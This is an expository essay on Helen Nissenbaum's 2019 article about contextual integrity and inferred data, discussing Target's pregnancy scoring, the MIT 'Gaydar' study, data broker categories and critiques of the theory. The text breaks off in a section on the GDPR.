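# Helen Nissenbaum's "Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain" (2019)

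## The 2019 article and the theory of privacy it uses

Helen Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) is a law-journal article about how privacy rules apply when someone uses data about a person to infer more about them. Nissenbaum is a philosopher who teaches information science at Cornell Tech in New York City. She argues that drawing a sound inference does not by itself entitle anyone to hold the result, pass it on or act on it. A shop may obtain its sales records properly and correctly infer from them that a customer is pregnant, but whether it may have that fact is a separate moral question. She also concedes that her theory of privacy is hard to apply to raw signals, such as mouse clicks and satellite coordinates, because people have no social rules about a signal until they know what it means.

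The article appeared in January 2019 in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, in an issue called *The Problem of Theorizing Privacy*. The issue grew out of a conference at Tel Aviv University a year earlier, and some of its contributors reworked older accounts of privacy. Lisa Austin returned to Alan Westin's 1967 book, which treated privacy largely as control over information about oneself, and Michael Birnhack defended a version of control for medical research data. Nissenbaum thinks a theory of privacy should not start from control. Her alternative, contextual integrity, dates from 2004, and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) was the first comprehensive account of it. About a third of the 2019 article restates the theory as four theses, each building on the one before, and its argument about inference depends on them.

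### The four theses

Nissenbaum's theory starts by defining privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is the passage of information about a person from one party to another. She chose the bland word "flow" because "share", "collect" and "disseminate" carry assumptions that she wanted to state separately. She rejects the equation of privacy with secrecy, so she does not treat collecting data as a violation in itself or withholding it as good in itself. If privacy were secrecy, a patient would lose some of it every time she described a symptom to her doctor, and people would have to trade privacy against health, security or convenience almost everywhere. For Nissenbaum, the patient loses no privacy, because that flow is appropriate.

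The second thesis defines appropriate flows as those that conform to the privacy norms of their context. A context is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare or education, with its own roles, activities, purposes and values. A hospital building is not itself a context, although it usually houses healthcare. A privacy norm is a social rule about which flows are appropriate in a context, and it may be a statute or an unwritten habit. For example, coworkers do not ask one another about salaries, but taxpayers must report their earnings to the revenue service. Government officials are not allowed to know how a citizen voted, but citizens expect to know how their representatives voted.

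This thesis departs from "notice and choice", the system in which a website posts a privacy policy and treats the visitor's agreement as sufficient. That system allows any practice, as long as the company announced it and the user had a chance to refuse. Nissenbaum doesn't object to norms that include a procedure, but she holds that the practice itself must also be acceptable.

According to the third thesis, a complete privacy norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information is about), the information type and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality, a warrant, a legal duty or a sale. The norm defines the three parties by their roles, so it matters, for example, that the recipient is a doctor, with a doctor's training and obligations.

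When a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she has tuberculosis, she is both the sender and the subject, the doctor is the recipient, the diagnosis is the information type, and confidentiality is the transmission principle. Each of these parameters can be changed while the others stay the same.

- **Information type.** The patient tells the doctor about her church donations. The people and the promise of confidence are as before, but the information has no obvious place in a consultation.
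- **Subject.** She reports her brother-in-law's tuberculosis. That may help to trace the infection, but she is now speaking about somebody else's illness.
- **Sender.** Her landlord tells the doctor about her diagnosis. The doctor learns a true and useful fact through a channel that patients do not expect.
- **Transmission principle.** The doctor hears the diagnosis on terms that let him sell it. The patient now has a reason to keep quiet.
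- **Recipient.** She has to tell her employer, who may have an interest in getting rid of her. Nissenbaum lists prospective employers, along with advertisers and the press, among those whom medical confidentiality should keep out.

A public health office is also a new recipient, but Nissenbaum holds that contextual integrity may support giving it a patient's information even against the patient's wishes, since officials who can combine many reports can find a hazard and contain a disease. In practice the doctor would send the report and the law would require it, so the sender and the transmission principle change along with the recipient. An analyst who recorded only the diagnosis and the lack of consent could not distinguish this disclosure from one to an employer.

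Nissenbaum also uses the five parameters to argue against the idea that information is either private or public. She argues that a street camera removes reciprocity, a transmission principle, even though any passer-by sees the same people, because those people can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching the screen. Similarly, she argues that a paper court file in a courthouse and a searchable copy online may hold identical words, but comparing all five parameters can still reveal differences that the phrase "public is public" hides. In the slides for a November 2025 lecture, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2025), she extends this criticism to notice and choice, which in her view reduces privacy to the transmission principle and then accepts only one value for it.

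Some evidence supports the list of five parameters. Nissenbaum reports that a close analysis of American privacy rules for health and financial information found all five in them. One health rule, as she gives it, lets an institution release psychotherapy notes to the patient only if the patient's psychiatrist consents. She also cites two large surveys that she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short descriptions of information practices. Respondents were sensitive to all five parameters, and when a description left some out, different people filled them in differently. This is good evidence that the five matter, though it cannot show that nothing else does. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has argued for a sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the information. By 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded", because a company that could not lawfully receive certain data from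 another company can often acquire the data by buying that company.

### Judging the norms themselves

So far the theory only compares a practice with existing norms, and those norms can be bad. Under the fourth thesis, an evaluator judges privacy norms in three layers: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the functions, purposes and values of the context.

Suppose employers ask for access to medical records. The first layer concerns interests: patients could lose jobs, and employers could gain healthier staff. Nissenbaum observes that many privacy debates consider only interests, with each side adding up what it would gain or lose. The second layer adds values such as fairness and autonomy. An employer who rejects someone over a diagnosis may be treating her unjustly as well as harming her prospects. The third layer, which Nissenbaum regards as distinctive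 of her theory, concerns the purposes of the context, in this case healthcare. She credits Priscilla Regan's work on the social value of privacy as an influence. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, move between doctors or stay away altogether. This endangers their own health and other people's, so the flow to employers undermines the purpose of healthcare. The same purpose can favour the flow to the public health office.

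In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that her earlier work had put too little weight on these purposes, which she said define the essence of a context. She admits that they are also its most disputed part. People who agree that healthcare exists to relieve pain and cure disease still disagree about whether prevention matters more than cure, or whether doctors should steer their patients. Such disagreements carry over into the third layer, and the article gives no rule for ranking the layers when they conflict.

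The evaluation starts with a presumption in favour of entrenched norms, meaning those already established in a context. If the Census Bureau handed raw data to the immigration service, or a priest repeated a confession, Nissenbaum would initially treat it as a violation and require a justification for the new practice. Her reason is that an established norm probably represents a settlement reached over time among people with different interests, which should not be discarded lightly. The presumption gives way if the three-layer comparison shows that the new practice does better. Without this exception, the theory would rule out every beneficial new practice and provide no way to criticise old norms.

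Critics still find the theory too conservative. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) reports Ibo van de Poel's objection that contextual integrity can justify problematic technologies as long as they follow established norms. Nissenbaum anticipated that critical theorists might raise a similar objection, that practices become entrenched because they suit the powerful. Her answer is little more than a hope that honest evaluation will expose such cases. The fourth thesis does answer van de Poel in principle, because a practice can conform to a norm and still be judged wrong. In practice, however, the procedure in her 2010 book begins an evaluation when a new practice conflicts with an old norm, so a bad practice that has already become normal would not trigger one.

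A concession in the 2019 article helps here, although Nissenbaum made it for a different reason. Audiences kept showing her data practices so new that they had no sensible predecessor to compare them with. She now accepts that an evaluator does not need one, and that it can be enough to describe the flow in all five parameters and then go straight to interests, values and purposes. In her 2025 lecture slides, she keeps this position and applies these three layers wherever norms are unclear, contested or missing. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could in principle judge a long-established practice without a newer one to compare it with. Without the comparison to an entrenched norm, however, the evaluator loses the quick first verdict it used to supply.

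### The data food chain

The second half of the article concentrates on one parameter, the information type, and on what happens to it when people derive new information from old. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, where animals higher up depend on those below them for food. Higher-order data in a data food chain depend on the lower-order data from which someone has computed, deduced or otherwise inferred them.

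She introduces the idea with two cases that she calls quaint by present standards. In the 1980s, database matching, which meant running computations across separate sets of records, raised a new alarm about privacy. One could compare a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees to find the names on both. Neither list recorded fraud, so the accusation came from combining them and assuming that someone on the federal payroll should not be claiming welfare. Some people celebrated the technique as a way to root out waste, others attacked it as a threat to individual rights, and Congress was worried enough to pass the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988.

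The other case is a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, as Nissenbaum retells it. At a party, a priest mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later another man greets the priest warmly and remarks that he was the first person to confess to him. A guest who has heard both remarks now knows that the man is a murderer, although the priest named nobody and the man disclosed only how he knew the priest. If both remarks are true, this conclusion follows without any assumption about how people usually behave, which the match between the two databases requires.

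Data are "higher" or "lower" only relative to other data. A finding of welfare fraud is higher-order relative to the two lists it was inferred from. If an agency then uses that finding to score how closely to watch a household, the finding is lower-order relative to the score. Nissenbaum offers the food chain as a helpful metaphor and says it is not a precise theoretical construct. The metaphor is inexact because a predator uses up its prey, whereas an inference leaves the original data available for further inferences.

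### Uptake in machine learning

In December 2021, Nissenbaum presented the argument to computer scientists in a talk, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data (food) Chain*, at a privacy workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers have since used the wider theory, contextual integrity, to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *IDP-Bench* (2026), which tests how these models handle information that concerns several people at once, describes the theory as a well-established approach for this purpose.

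Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) examined whether those researchers apply the theory correctly. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they checked nine works on language models against the four theses from the 2019 article.

| Thesis | Works that met it, out of nine | What the others did |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy is appropriate flow | 1 | Measured leaks of sensitive data, data minimization or breaches of regulations |
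| Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms | 0 | Used statutes, survey answers or general instructions such as "share minimal information" |
| Norms have five parameters | 7 | Used three parameters, or did not mention them |
| Norms need ethical evaluation | 0 | Left legitimacy out of scope, or took laws and survey answers as settling it |

Researchers have generally borrowed the five-part template without most of the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu think the work's claims to measure privacy as contextual integrity are therefore inaccurate, though they do not consider the work worthless. They object to relying on statutes because a legal act can still violate a norm, as when someone photographs a stranger on a train. They object to surveys because a preference is not a norm. People may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases, for example, but the rule can still serve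 public health.

The zero for the second thesis probably reflects a demanding standard as much as careless research. Nissenbaum's own 2025 slides present surveys as a way to discover norms, for instance by asking whether a professor may tell the head of department about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point but want experts to deliberate afterwards, which is a lot to ask of a team building a benchmark. The zero for the fourth thesis is harder to excuse, since none of the nine works mentioned the three-layer evaluation.

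## A shop infers pregnancy from purchases

The three-layer evaluation that those researchers left out matters most when a company learns something intimate without anyone leaking it. One of Nissenbaum's examples is Target, an American department store chain that used shopping records to work out which customers were pregnant. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a report in the New York Times Magazine, made the case famous.

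### What Target did

In 2002 two marketers at Target asked Andrew Pole, a statistician who had just joined the company, whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant "even if she didn't want us to know". New parents change their shopping habits, but birth records are usually public, so competitors send families many offers as soon as a baby arrives. Target's marketers wanted to reach parents before then, in the second trimester, when most expectant mothers start buying things like maternity clothes and prenatal vitamins.

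Target already kept a file on each regular shopper's purchases, along with details such as her age and estimated salary. It also ran a baby-shower registry, where some women had given their due dates. Pole's team looked at how these women's shopping changed as the date approached. The women bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc during the first twenty weeks. When a shopper suddenly bought a lot of scent-free soap and very large bags of cotton balls, it suggested that the birth was near.

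Pole could use a shopper's purchases of about 25 products to give her a "pregnancy prediction" score and an estimated due date. He ran the model on every regular female shopper in the national database, whether or not she had joined the registry, and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant. The marketers used the list to send coupons timed to the stage of pregnancy. When tests showed that some women reacted badly, the marketers put a lawn mower next to the nappies and wine glasses next to the baby clothes so that the offers looked random.

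Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but would not identify any. Pole had himself described the model in a conference talk in October 2010, so Duhigg's account is not the only evidence that it existed. According to a blog post about that talk, Abbott Analytics' *Predictive Analytics World Had the Target Story First* (2012), the model raised the number of women Target knew or suspected to be pregnant to 30 per cent above the number who had told the company. The figure does not show how many of the women added by the model were actually pregnant.

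Most people know the case through a story with much weaker support. Duhigg writes that a man went to a Target near Minneapolis to complain that the company was sending his daughter, who was still at school, coupons for cots and baby clothes. When the manager rang a few days later to apologise again, the father admitted that she was due in August. Duhigg's source was an employee who took part in the conversation, and Duhigg gives no evidence that the model had identified the girl.

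Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who had booked Pole for the conference and later introduced him to Duhigg. Siegel calls the link to the model unsubstantiated and adds that Target designed its mixed mailings so that a father wouldn't notice them. (Duhigg doesn't date the switch to mixed mailings exactly, so the teenager's mailing may have come earlier.) Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, quotes Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who has built similar systems for retailers. Fung points to all the women who must have received such coupons though they weren't pregnant, and he suspects that Target mixed its offers because it knew this. A sceptical essay in the AI Incident Database, *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), adds that even a random mailing would sometimes reach a pregnant teenager whose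 father didn't know.

Nissenbaum does not mention the father. Her argument requires only that a shop analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers, and there is good evidence that one did.

### Three premises that protect the inference

Nissenbaum asks why such practices are so hard to argue against when common sense condemns them. She blames three premises behind current privacy regulation. The first is that a company is entitled to the data it collects, because customers hand them over in exchange for a service. Companies assert this entitlement in privacy policies they write themselves. The second is that data holdings are property, which a company may sell, swap or acquire by buying the firm that has them. Nearly all privacy policies have a clause allowing for a takeover.

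The third premise is that a company does not compromise anyone's privacy by inferring something from data it lawfully holds. Its defenders appeal to the First Amendment, the freedom to think and do research, and an owner's right to use what it owns. The premise is somewhat persuasive, since a cashier who notices vitamins and cotton balls and guesses that a customer is pregnant has done nothing wrong, and a law against guessing would be absurd. But Target went further than a cashier usually would by putting its guesses on a list and acting on them.

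To show where the premises lead, Nissenbaum gives the example of a medical insurance company that acquires a fitness-tracking company's data, including users' weight, step counts, calorie intake and cholesterol levels, and uses it to predict who has a heart condition. If the rules for the fitness data also apply to predictions made from it, the insurer may treat those predictions as freely as it treats the step counts. Yet if a doctor had diagnosed the same condition in a clinic, strict medical confidentiality would apply. Nissenbaum says that people who justify the insurer in this way confuse "what is possible with what is morally defensible".

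Common sense tends to extend the norms about pregnancy down the chain to purchases of lotion and vitamins. Nissenbaum argues that norms don't automatically carry over in either direction. The moral evaluation of later flows and uses doesn't depend on the logical, statistical or algorithmic principles behind the inference. An evaluator should therefore ask the same questions about Target's score as about any other information on a pregnancy, including who has it and on what terms, and she can't answer them by checking the statistics.

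Accuracy still matters when the evaluator considers the interests at stake, because a poor model harms people whom a better one would spare. Duhigg reports an employee's made-up example of a shopper with an 87 per cent chance of being pregnant, and about thirteen in a hundred women with that score would not be pregnant. Nissenbaum wants companies to answer for their false positives and false negatives. Her thesis rules out only the argument that a company may have and use information because it inferred it correctly.

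She finds support for this in the work of Jane Yakowitz, a legal scholar who generally criticises privacy restrictions on data. Yakowitz proposed penalties, even criminal ones, for researchers who identify people in anonymised datasets. Her proposal assumes that a researcher who can extract a fact may still have no right to do so.

### Restricting the source data

Norms for higher-order data do not automatically apply to the lower-order data from which they are inferred, but Nissenbaum thinks a good argument can sometimes justify tighter rules on lower-order data because of what those data reveal. She expects some readers to find this absurd and offers three precedents.

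Nissenbaum's first precedent is the American Social Security number, a string of digits that reveals little about its holder. Critics warned for decades that it could become a universal identifier, but demands to restrict it succeeded only after its role in identity fraud came to light. Her second precedent is telephone metadata, such as the numbers a person has called. Law enforcement had long considered itself free to collect metadata because they were not the content of a conversation. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency in 2013, many people demanded limits on what phone companies pass to the government. As she tells it, this case is a precedent for public demand more than for a settled rule. In both cases, people objected to the use of lower-order personal data because of what others could do with the data or learn from them.

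Her third precedent is ammonium nitrate fertilizer, an ingredient of the Oklahoma City bomb. The bombers needed about as much as a farmer would spread on 12.5 acres of corn, an amount that would not have raised suspicion. Nobody would defend a bomb by saying that each ingredient is harmless. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed requiring anyone who bought more than a set amount of the fertilizer to register. The proposal shows that regulators took the idea seriously, but not that they carried it out.

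The analogy holds on the two points Nissenbaum needs. The moral status of a product doesn't follow from the moral status of its parts, and a dangerous product can justify a check on an ingredient that most people use innocently. The analogy fails in other respects. Almost nobody has a good reason to make a fertilizer bomb, but a doctor may have an excellent reason to predict heart disease from the same data the insurer uses. Regulators also know what to watch for, because the recipe is familiar and a bomb takes a lot of fertilizer. But few people would have expected unscented lotion to reveal anything about a shopper before Pole's team looked, and one shopper's ordinary purchases were enough for a prediction.

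A sensible rule for Target would also have to differ from the fertilizer rule. The shop cannot avoid learning what it sells, but a regulator could limit how long it keeps purchases linked to a customer's name, or forbid it to use them to estimate how likely the customer is to be pregnant.

### The three layers applied to Target

Nissenbaum applies her three-layer evaluation to targeted advertising in general. She finds that profiling serves advertising networks while arguably harming the people profiled, that it has discriminated by gender and race, and that it seems to reduce consumers' trust in online commerce. She does not apply the evaluation to the pregnancy case, so the application that follows is this report's.

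Under the established norm, a shop learns of a pregnancy when the customer mentions it, for instance by joining the baby registry. Pole's score gave Target the same information without her saying anything. This is a presumptive violation, which Target would have to justify.

The first layer of evaluation compares the interests of those affected. The company stood to gain customers for years, and some women used the discounts they received. But a coupon can reveal a pregnancy to whoever opens the post, and a woman who has miscarried may keep receiving offers for cots. Duhigg gives no figures for such harms, so comparing interests doesn't settle much on its own.

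The second layer counts more heavily against Target. A pregnant woman normally decides whom to tell and when, and Target took part of that decision away from her by predicting her pregnancy. The camouflage made this worse, since she could hardly object to something the company was hiding. An executive told Duhigg that the coupons worked as long as the woman did not think anyone had spied on her, which suggests the company expected many customers to refuse if it asked.

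The purposes of the context favour one side less clearly here than in healthcare. A market exists partly to bring goods to people who want them, and a well-timed coupon helps do that. But a market also depends on buyers trusting sellers, and some women might buy their vitamins elsewhere if they knew what Target inferred from them, though nobody seems to have tested this. On balance, the evaluation goes against secret scoring, mainly because of the second layer, but not against coupons for expectant mothers. Target could have invited more women to join the registry. Nissenbaum generally prefers adjustments of this kind, such as limiting recipients or requiring authorisation, to an outright ban.

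### Whether a judge would agree

A court might well reach the opposite result. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) imagines a neutral judge applying the theory in good faith to a dispute between a company and a customer. The judge has to weigh autonomy, efficiency, wealth and many other values without any ranking among them, and could defend a ruling for either side.

The parties can also dispute what the context is. Supporters of the theory have compared Google's search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' records confidential. Diamantis recalls that his library required his driving licence before issuing a card, so by the same comparison Google could require identification before a search. Target's lawyers could describe a relationship in which regular customers expect personal offers, and the other side could describe a woman buying lotion. Diamantis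 expects the party with more money and more practice in court to win such arguments.

He also argues that gradual change favours companies, because a patient firm can alter its practices in steps too small for anyone to notice. Once people have come to expect the new practice, the theory treats it as the norm. Judges' mistakes add to this drift, since a mistaken ruling for the customer lasts only until the company returns with a slightly different practice, while a mistaken ruling for the company shapes what everyone expects afterwards. Target's history gives this some support. Siegel remembers that the analysts in Pole's audience showed no reaction to the pregnancy model in 2010, and Abbott Analytics suspected in 2012 that most retailers did the same. The outcry that year suggests that the norm had changed within the trade but not among the public.

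Nissenbaum answers part of this in her 2019 remarks on norms set by the powerful, where she relies on the three-layer evaluation to expose such norms. But her answer then depends more on the layers that Diamantis finds indeterminate.

A principle near the end of Nissenbaum's article may help more. She wants companies to have to prove that their inferences do no harm and meet people's expectations. If a judge found both sides equally convincing, that burden of proof would decide the case for the customer. But she does not develop the principle into a legal rule, and a company could still dispute what counts as harm. Diamantis is predicting how imaginary lawsuits would go, and he allows that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available.

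### An inference without a sender

A more basic difficulty with applying the theory to Target is that a flow needs a sender. Each customer gave Target a record of her purchases, but nobody told Target she was pregnant. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) grants that, at first glance, contextual integrity seems as vulnerable to inference as the theories it was meant to improve on. The insurer example makes this problem hard to see because one company obtains data from another, and the five parameters can describe that transfer.

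Nissenbaum can respond in two ways. She treats a company that learns something through analysis as a recipient, so a norm against its having the information still applies. This keeps the verdict but leaves the flow without a sender. She also evaluates later flows. At Target, analysts passed a list to marketers, and the coupons gave the rest of the household a strong hint. But if Target had computed the scores and left them in a file, there would have been no later flow to evaluate.

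Datta's proposed sixth parameter, use, would fill this gap. He pointed out that American privacy rules for health and finance often mention use. Nissenbaum became interested in the idea because of company takeovers, but it also suits the pregnancy case. Computing a score is a use of the sales records, so a norm could let a shop consult them to handle returns but not to predict pregnancies.

Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, have since built a framework with purpose as an explicit parameter. They argue that the original theory only implies purpose, as part of the transmission principle, and that analysts can therefore miss a change of use within a single context. In their example, a customer rates a delivery, and the delivery company, Foodinho, uses the rating first to evaluate its service and then to evaluate the courier as a worker. The information, sender and recipient are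 unchanged. Roemmich and colleagues find the second use ambiguous and test it against minimum conditions for a dignified life that they take from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Their remedies include giving workers a chance to see and contest the evaluation. However, a purpose parameter depends on how narrowly people describe the purpose, and a rule that lets a shop use its records for "marketing" would also allow pregnancy scores.

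Even with purpose added, an analyst might examine each flow separately and miss how the flows depend on one another. Bailie and Gong (2025) raise this criticism in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, objecting that contextual integrity treats such flows as "analytically discrete". They write about official statistics, where an agency lets researchers study confidential records and the researchers then publish their findings. The publication is legitimate only if the access was proper, and the value of the publication often justifies the access.

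Target's data flows also depended on one another. Women on the registry gave their due dates willingly, and the company used their shopping patterns to make predictions about women who had disclosed nothing. An analyst who examined the registry and the sales records separately would find only consent and ordinary bookkeeping. Nissenbaum is willing to restrict lower-order data because of what they reveal, which already requires looking at both the data and what can be inferred from them. But none of the five parameters records where a piece of information came from. In 2019 she was working with Datta and two other computer scientists, Sebastian Benthall and Michael Tschantz, on a supplement to the theory called "origin", because they feared that information type alone might no longer give enough protection.

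The need to look downstream is clearest in Nissenbaum's discussion of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data Facebook had gathered about its users. She argues that people were angry about the missing consent, but also because they thought the firm an unacceptable recipient and its purpose, manipulating voters, a betrayal. On her account, the affair damaged the functioning of democratic government as well as users' interests, even though it did not stray far from the three premises. People had supplied the data while socialising, so an evaluator who considered only the purposes of friendship would have missed the political damage. Nissenbaum offers no evidence that the firm changed any votes, so her case is stronger on the aim of the use than on its effects.

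## Inferred sexual orientation, broker profiles and lists of sensitive data

Many privacy laws list sensitive types of information, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, and require extra protection for them. A legislator who shared Diamantis's worry about judges weighing values without a ranking might prefer such a list, because a company can check its records against it without debating the purposes of healthcare or the market. But the list helps only if it covers the information that can hurt people, and two cases in Nissenbaum's 2019 article show how inference gets around it. In the "Gaydar" study, two students inferred sexual orientation, a listed trait, from data that were not on any list. In the other, data brokers invented a category of person for marketing that legislators had never thought to list.

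### Sexual orientation from a list of friends

Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), carried out the Gaydar study for a class on internet law and ethics. Marcus (2009) reports in *'Too much information'* that they analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles of MIT students and alumni. Their main measure was the percentage of a user's friends who described themselves as gay men. According to their abstract, quoted on the statistics blog FlowingData, they used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to make a prediction about the user from that percentage.

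The analysis included 1,544 men who said they were straight, 33 who said they were gay and 21 who said they were bisexual, according to DaniWeb, a technology site relaying a Boston Globe article. The percentage of gay men among a gay man's friends was between 3 and 18.3 times as high as among a straight man's. The method was less successful at identifying lesbians and bisexual people.

Jernigan and Mistree then tried the program on men who had not stated their orientation. They personally knew ten of these men to be gay, and the program predicted that all ten were. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program that labelled every man gay would also have scored ten out of ten, and the check could not measure how many straight men the program would mislabel.

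Such errors matter more when a trait is uncommon. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) work through a hypothetical program that is right about 90 per cent of gay people and 90 per cent of straight people, in a population where 4 per cent are gay. Among 1,000 people, it would identify 36 of the 40 who are gay but also label 96 straight people as gay, so only 27 per cent of its "gay" labels would be correct. About 2 per cent of the MIT men who stated an orientation said they were gay, and at that rate only about 16 per cent of the labels would be correct. The inference can still do harm when it is wrong, because a man whose employer or family believes he is gay may suffer for it whether or not he is.

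Kevin Bankston, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Marcus that the study gave people a good reason to hide their lists of friends. Hiding them would not have stopped Jernigan and Mistree, who belonged to the MIT network and could see its members' profiles anyway. The prediction also depended on what a man's friends had said about themselves, which he could not control.

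Nissenbaum discusses the case in terms of what Facebook itself might learn. Users may accept that the company knows who their friends are and still be appalled that it knows their sexual orientation. She argues that if the norm lets Facebook have that information only when a user posts it, the company violates the norm by getting it from a data broker or from its own analysis. In the actual study, however, the recipients were two fellow students. A man might object to them more than to Facebook, or less, and listing "sexual orientation" in a statute can't capture that difference.

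### A category invented for marketing

Data brokers gather personal data from many sources and sell the data or profiles built from it. They sort people into groups with names such as "Affluent Baby Boomer" and "Urban Scramble". Nissenbaum focuses on "Rural Everlasting", which she describes as older, less educated rural people with low net worth.

The name "Rural Everlasting" appears in the findings of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which investigated nine brokers. The FTC (2014) defines the group slightly differently from Nissenbaum, as single men and women over 66 with little education and little wealth. Lists of sensitive data don't usually include any of these traits, but the FTC counted the group among the brokers' "potentially sensitive" categories. Its findings, reprinted by the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, in *The FTC databroker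 report*, indicate that this was because the category highlights age. Rural Everlasting therefore appears on at least one list of sensitive categories, but the FTC was only describing what it had found, which gave nobody in the group any legal protection.

The agency's proposals show the limits of listing sensitive data. It asked Congress to make shops obtain express consent before sharing sensitive information, such as health information, with brokers. A shop could comply fully and a broker could still build the group "Rural Everlasting" from age, schooling and wealth. Another proposal would require brokers to tell consumers that they derive inferences from raw data, which would cover such a group whatever it contained. One broker in the investigation had 3,000 data segments for nearly every American consumer, so a legislator who tried to list the troubling ones would always be behind.

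Nissenbaum compares the broker category Rural Everlasting with heart disease, which a doctor can predict from blood pressure, weight, smoking and similar factors. Heart disease had a name before anyone ran the analysis, and the doctor may be able to confirm it by other means. Rural Everlasting, by contrast, does not refer to anything people already recognised. Brokers presumably looked for clusters in their data, found one that predicted spending, and labelled it.

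Nissenbaum sees no sharp distinction, for privacy purposes, between a prediction of heart disease, which concerns someone's body, and a sales label such as Rural Everlasting. Both put people into a meaningful class so that somebody can treat them differently. A prediction of heart disease may lead to preventive treatment, but also to higher premiums or worse job prospects. A person labelled Rural Everlasting may stop seeing certain discounts or may pay different prices.

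The line between invented and natural categories is also blurry in medicine. Irritable bowel syndrome began as a label for symptoms that tend to occur together, and doctors and patients now treat it as a condition people have. Other invented categories can come to seem natural in the same way once enough people use them. Nissenbaum adds, following Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, that even then one should keep asking whose interests the definition serves.

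Her argument overlooks a difference between a diagnosis and a broker's label. If a doctor wrongly diagnoses heart disease, the patient can ask for another test. But a 70-year-old widow with little schooling and little money belongs to Rural Everlasting by definition. She can correct a mistaken age or income but can't show that the label itself is false, so she can only object to what companies do with it. That seems to strengthen Nissenbaum's case for looking at treatment, but it also means that a right to correct errors, which helps the patient, does little for the widow.

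A program may learn that certain people are likely to give in to a certain offer, and target them, without anyone knowing what they have in common. Nissenbaum raises this possibility but leaves it aside as speculative and outside her expertise. Nobody could add such a group to a list of sensitive data, because nobody would have a name or description for it.

### What Nissenbaum objects to in 2019

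The 2019 article's criticism of sensitive categories is narrower than these cases might suggest. Under her third thesis, Nissenbaum opposes accounts that rest privacy on a single factor, such as the sensitivity of the information or the subject's control over it. She allows that dividing information into sensitive and non-sensitive can make sense in a carefully defined setting. A hospital, for instance, might let fewer people see records of mental disorders than records of most other conditions.

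In a footnote to her conclusion, Nissenbaum also concedes that this difficulty affects any approach whose rules depend on the meaning of the data. That includes her own theory, which uses contextual norms, as well as approaches that label medical and financial data as sensitive. A norm about sexual orientation, like an entry on a list of sensitive data, applies to a meaningful type of information. It gives a website no guidance on how to handle friend lists from which someone might one day infer sexual orientation.

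*What's Privacy Good for?* argues more harshly that, because contextual integrity deals only with meaningful data, the theory is "incapable" of identifying violations by the many AI services that constantly draw inferences. That goes too far, because once a company has inferred that a man is gay, that inference is as meaningful as if he had said so, and the theory can judge who may have it. The objection is much stronger before the inference, when an evaluator must decide what to do with data whose implications nobody has worked out yet. Raw sensor signals make that problem worse.

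### What people judge when they judge sensitivity

Surveys have long asked people to rate how sensitive different types of information are, and policymakers have used the answers. In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) tested whether such ratings mean much on their own. They repeated key parts of the older surveys and then gave 569 respondents short vignettes, systematically varying who received the data and how the recipient used it. Respondents rated how well each vignette met their privacy expectations.

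The ratings for sensitive information depended heavily on the recipient and the use, and much less on respondents' general attitudes to privacy. The researchers had used Alan Westin's scheme to sort people into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned", and even the unconcerned rated the vignettes, on average, as failing to meet their expectations. So a pollster who asks how sensitive a diagnosis is, without mentioning who gets it or why, leaves out much of what people would use to answer. The ratings are good evidence against using sensitivity alone to predict what people expect, but they don't settle what the law should protect, since people can expect too little.

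A more recent survey asked about information that nobody had disclosed. Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi presented it at a June 2026 symposium on contextual integrity, and Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider (2026) summarise it in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*. The survey gave 598 people vignettes about outputs of AI systems. The vignettes varied the type of information, the recipient (including advertisers, government agencies, technology firms and medical teams) and "data distance", the researchers' term for how far the output feels from the person it describes. A prediction about someone's distant future is more distant than an inference about their present state.

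Participants found it more appropriate to pass on close outputs than distant ones, particularly when the information concerned identity or major life events. They also felt that close outputs belonged more to them. So people may not regard "has heart disease" and "will have heart disease in twenty years" as the same type of information, although both might be listed under health. But the researchers described the outputs as serving the public interest, to separate the effect of purpose from the effects of distance and recipient. Participants might well judge the same outputs differently if a shop wanted them for marketing, as Target did.

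### Inferred data in European law

The best-known list is in Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. An organisation may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

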